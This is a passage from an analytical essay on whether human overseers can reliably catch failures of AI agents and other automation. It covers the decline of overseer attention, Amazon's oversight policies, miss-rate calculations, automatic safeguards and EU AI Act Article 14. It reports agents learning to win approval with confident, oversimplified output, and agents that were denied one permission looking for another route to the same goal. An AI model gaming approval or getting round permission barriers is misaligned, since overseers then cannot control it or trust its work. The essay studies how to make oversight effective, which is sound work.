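The best reply to Green is that a weak check can be better than none. An official who catches only one wrongful decision in five still spares some people harm, and a long approval process could delay useful systems as well as bad ones. But this justifies the official only as an extra safeguard, because if an agency adopts a worse algorithm expecting her to catch the errors, the public may end up less safe than with a better algorithm and no official. Green's evidence concerns government decisions, and operators of aircraft and reactors usually get more training and clearer feedback, but his demand for evidence applies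 equally to them.

### Overseers who get worse with use

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim about AI agents, that the act of overseeing them weakens the abilities oversight requires. Some of this is Bainbridge's old argument about skills that fade without practice. Their addition is a loop that runs through the agent's training:

1. The agent produces more material than its user can follow, so she starts approving it without reading closely.
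2. Developers treat her approvals as a sign of good work and use them to train or evaluate the system.
3. The system gets better at winning approval, for example with confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
4. She finds even less reason to look closely, and the next round of approvals is worth less.

Good evidence supports the first step, including Anthropic's test in which people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The third step is plausible because users tend to prefer AI models that agree with them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential", and they cite no study that observed it from start to finish. Their paper is a position paper, and some of the evidence on fading abilities is weak, such as an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

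They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is running. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that users rarely read explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. The third is that well-trained AI will soon need no overseer. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that current laws require oversight anyway.

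Their answer on tools overlooks the possibility that a good enough tool could take over most of the checking, without needing to improve the person's judgement. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer caught far more of the planted commands than people did. Such a tool would still need its own independent test.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. An overseer could write down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Missing an error planted in the agent's work could trigger a break. Her employer could make sure she doesn't benefit from approving the work. These remedies are sensible, but most reduce throughput. If she has to reach her own decision first, the agent's recommendation no longer saves her much time. Tracking how long she takes over each review is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

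### Amazon's two policies

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that people can keep approving AI agents' actions reliably for long. He told The Register that they will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but ignore some after weeks of false ones. The Next Web reports on the interview in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

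Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. Whoever deployed an agent is responsible for an outage it causes, even if nobody approved the step that led to the outage. IBM has likewise called for human accountability throughout development and warned that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

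Knowing who is responsible doesn't restore a deleted database, however. Amazon's scheme prevents such damage through its other parts, which forbid some destructive actions outright, cap each agent's permissions and narrow them further for each task. Brandwine has seen agents that lacked permission for one action look for another way to reach the same goal, so these barriers have to block the result as well as the obvious command.

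Amazon itself had taken the opposite approach three months earlier. After a series of outages, it required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four serious incidents on the retail site in one week. According to the article's headline, a crash was caused by "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki.

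The two policies don't strictly conflict. A senior engineer who reads a finished change before it runs, with time to think, is more likely to catch a fault than someone who approves an agent's every step. But if the number of changes keeps rising, she will face the same pressure to approve them unread. Amazon doesn't appear to have published how many faulty changes its new rule has stopped, and a company would need to know that before relying on the rule.

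### One miss in a thousand

Suppose automation fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the target is at most one accident in 10 million hours, and a person is the only safeguard left. That person may then miss at most one failure in 1,000. The table shows what happens in this invented system if the person misses more.

| Failures she misses | Average time between accidents | How rarely the automation would have to fail to meet the target |
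|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million hours | Once in 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million hours | Once in 100,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours | Once in 1 million hours |
| 3 in 10 | 33,000 hours | Once in 3 million hours |

The last row is close to the results for the Volvo drivers and for mammographers in ordinary clinical conditions. A person who performs at that level still prevents seven accidents out of ten, so she is well worth having, but she can't prevent enough of them for this automation to meet this target.

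Trained operators with good displays and enough time should do better. SPAR-H, a method that American nuclear regulators use to estimate human error, starts with a 1 in 100 chance of a wrong diagnosis and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong action. These are starting values, not measurements of any one control room, and analysts adjust them for factors such as time pressure, stress and training. But even before adjustment, the chance of error for an operator who has to work out what has gone wrong before acting would be ten times the limit.

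Some operators may miss fewer than one in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need an operator to complete about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, because someone whose true miss rate is exactly one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of doing that by luck. If the operator misses one, the company would need about 4,740 trials in total.

Waiting for real failures would take 3,000 × 10,000 hours, or 30 million hours of operation. If no accident happened in that time, the company would have shown with the same confidence that the whole system meets its target, and wouldn't need a separate figure for the operator. So measuring the operator saves time only if the company can stage the failures.

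Staging failures convincingly is hard. The main test on the Volvo track worked only once per driver, because a driver who had just encountered the inflatable car would expect another. If operators needed 100 ordinary hours between tests to stop expecting them, 3,000 trials would take 300,000 hours of work. Testing 30 people 100 times each wouldn't give 3,000 independent results, since one inattentive person could account for most of the misses, and the next recruit might be just as inattentive. The trials would also cover only failures that somebody had thought to stage.

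Adding a second person helps less than it seems to. Two people who each miss 3% of failures would together miss less than 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. But if the same faulty display misleads both of them in 1% of failures, they will miss at least that 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the person never makes things worse. If she wrongly overrides working automation and causes an accident once in a million hours, that rate alone is ten times the target, even if she catches every real failure. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar error.

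### Where a machine has the last word

Some industries have given up on human reaction for their fastest or most dangerous failures:

| Safeguard | What the machine does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection system | Shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit | The limits, testing and repairs, and how to manage the plant afterwards |
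| Airborne collision avoidance | Tells the pilots of two converging aircraft to climb or descend | Pilots normally carry out the manoeuvre |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighters | Rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up just before a crash | Where and how low to fly, and whether to override the system |

Designers of many nuclear plants aim to make operator action unnecessary for about the first 30 minutes after a fault. This gives operators time to understand the problem before they have to act, whereas the Volvo drivers had three seconds.

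In air traffic, international rules require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance command even if the controller has told them to do the opposite. The need for this rule became clear in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, although their collision-avoidance system was commanding a climb. The other crew descended as their system commanded. Under the rule, the system's command overrides the controller's instruction, but the pilot usually still has to carry it out. Ground-collision avoidance does not rely on the pilot to respond, because it is also meant to save pilots who have lost consciousness. It activates only at almost the last moment, so that it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

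These machines work because each has a narrow task, a danger it can measure and a known action that usually makes things safer. Engineers can also test them thousands of times without the boredom or anticipation that can affect a person's responses. It would be much harder to build a machine that recognises a harmful code change, since no sensor measures harm. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a fixed barrier, such as a sandbox it can't leave or a database it can't delete.

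Automated safety systems still depend on people. The backup cooling at Three Mile Island started automatically, as designed, but was useless because workers had left valves closed two days earlier. Although the automation acted before the operators did, its success depended on maintenance work, on the managers who decided how carefully to do it, and on the operators, who were able to switch off the remaining pumps.

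### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
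- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

At least two competent people must normally confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

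These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, so Article 14 mostly affects them indirectly, through the European Commission, which takes it into account when writing AI rules under those laws.

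In terms of the three claims, Article 14 clearly requires authority and conditions that should make a person more reliable, but not proof that they do. A provider has to test the system, document its oversight measures and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and for most of the listed uses the provider can assess compliance itself. But the Act doesn't set a share of failures that an overseer must catch or require a trial with planted failures. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about governance frameworks in general, which specify what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether anyone realistically can.

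Because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, a regulator or a court could decide that oversight falls short if people reliably miss the failures it is meant to stop. Technical standards could specify how to test this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggests measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental workload is and whether the system recovers. Until someone requires such measurements, a provider can probably satisfy Article 14 with a clear display, a training course and a working stop button, without finding out how often the overseer presses the button in time.
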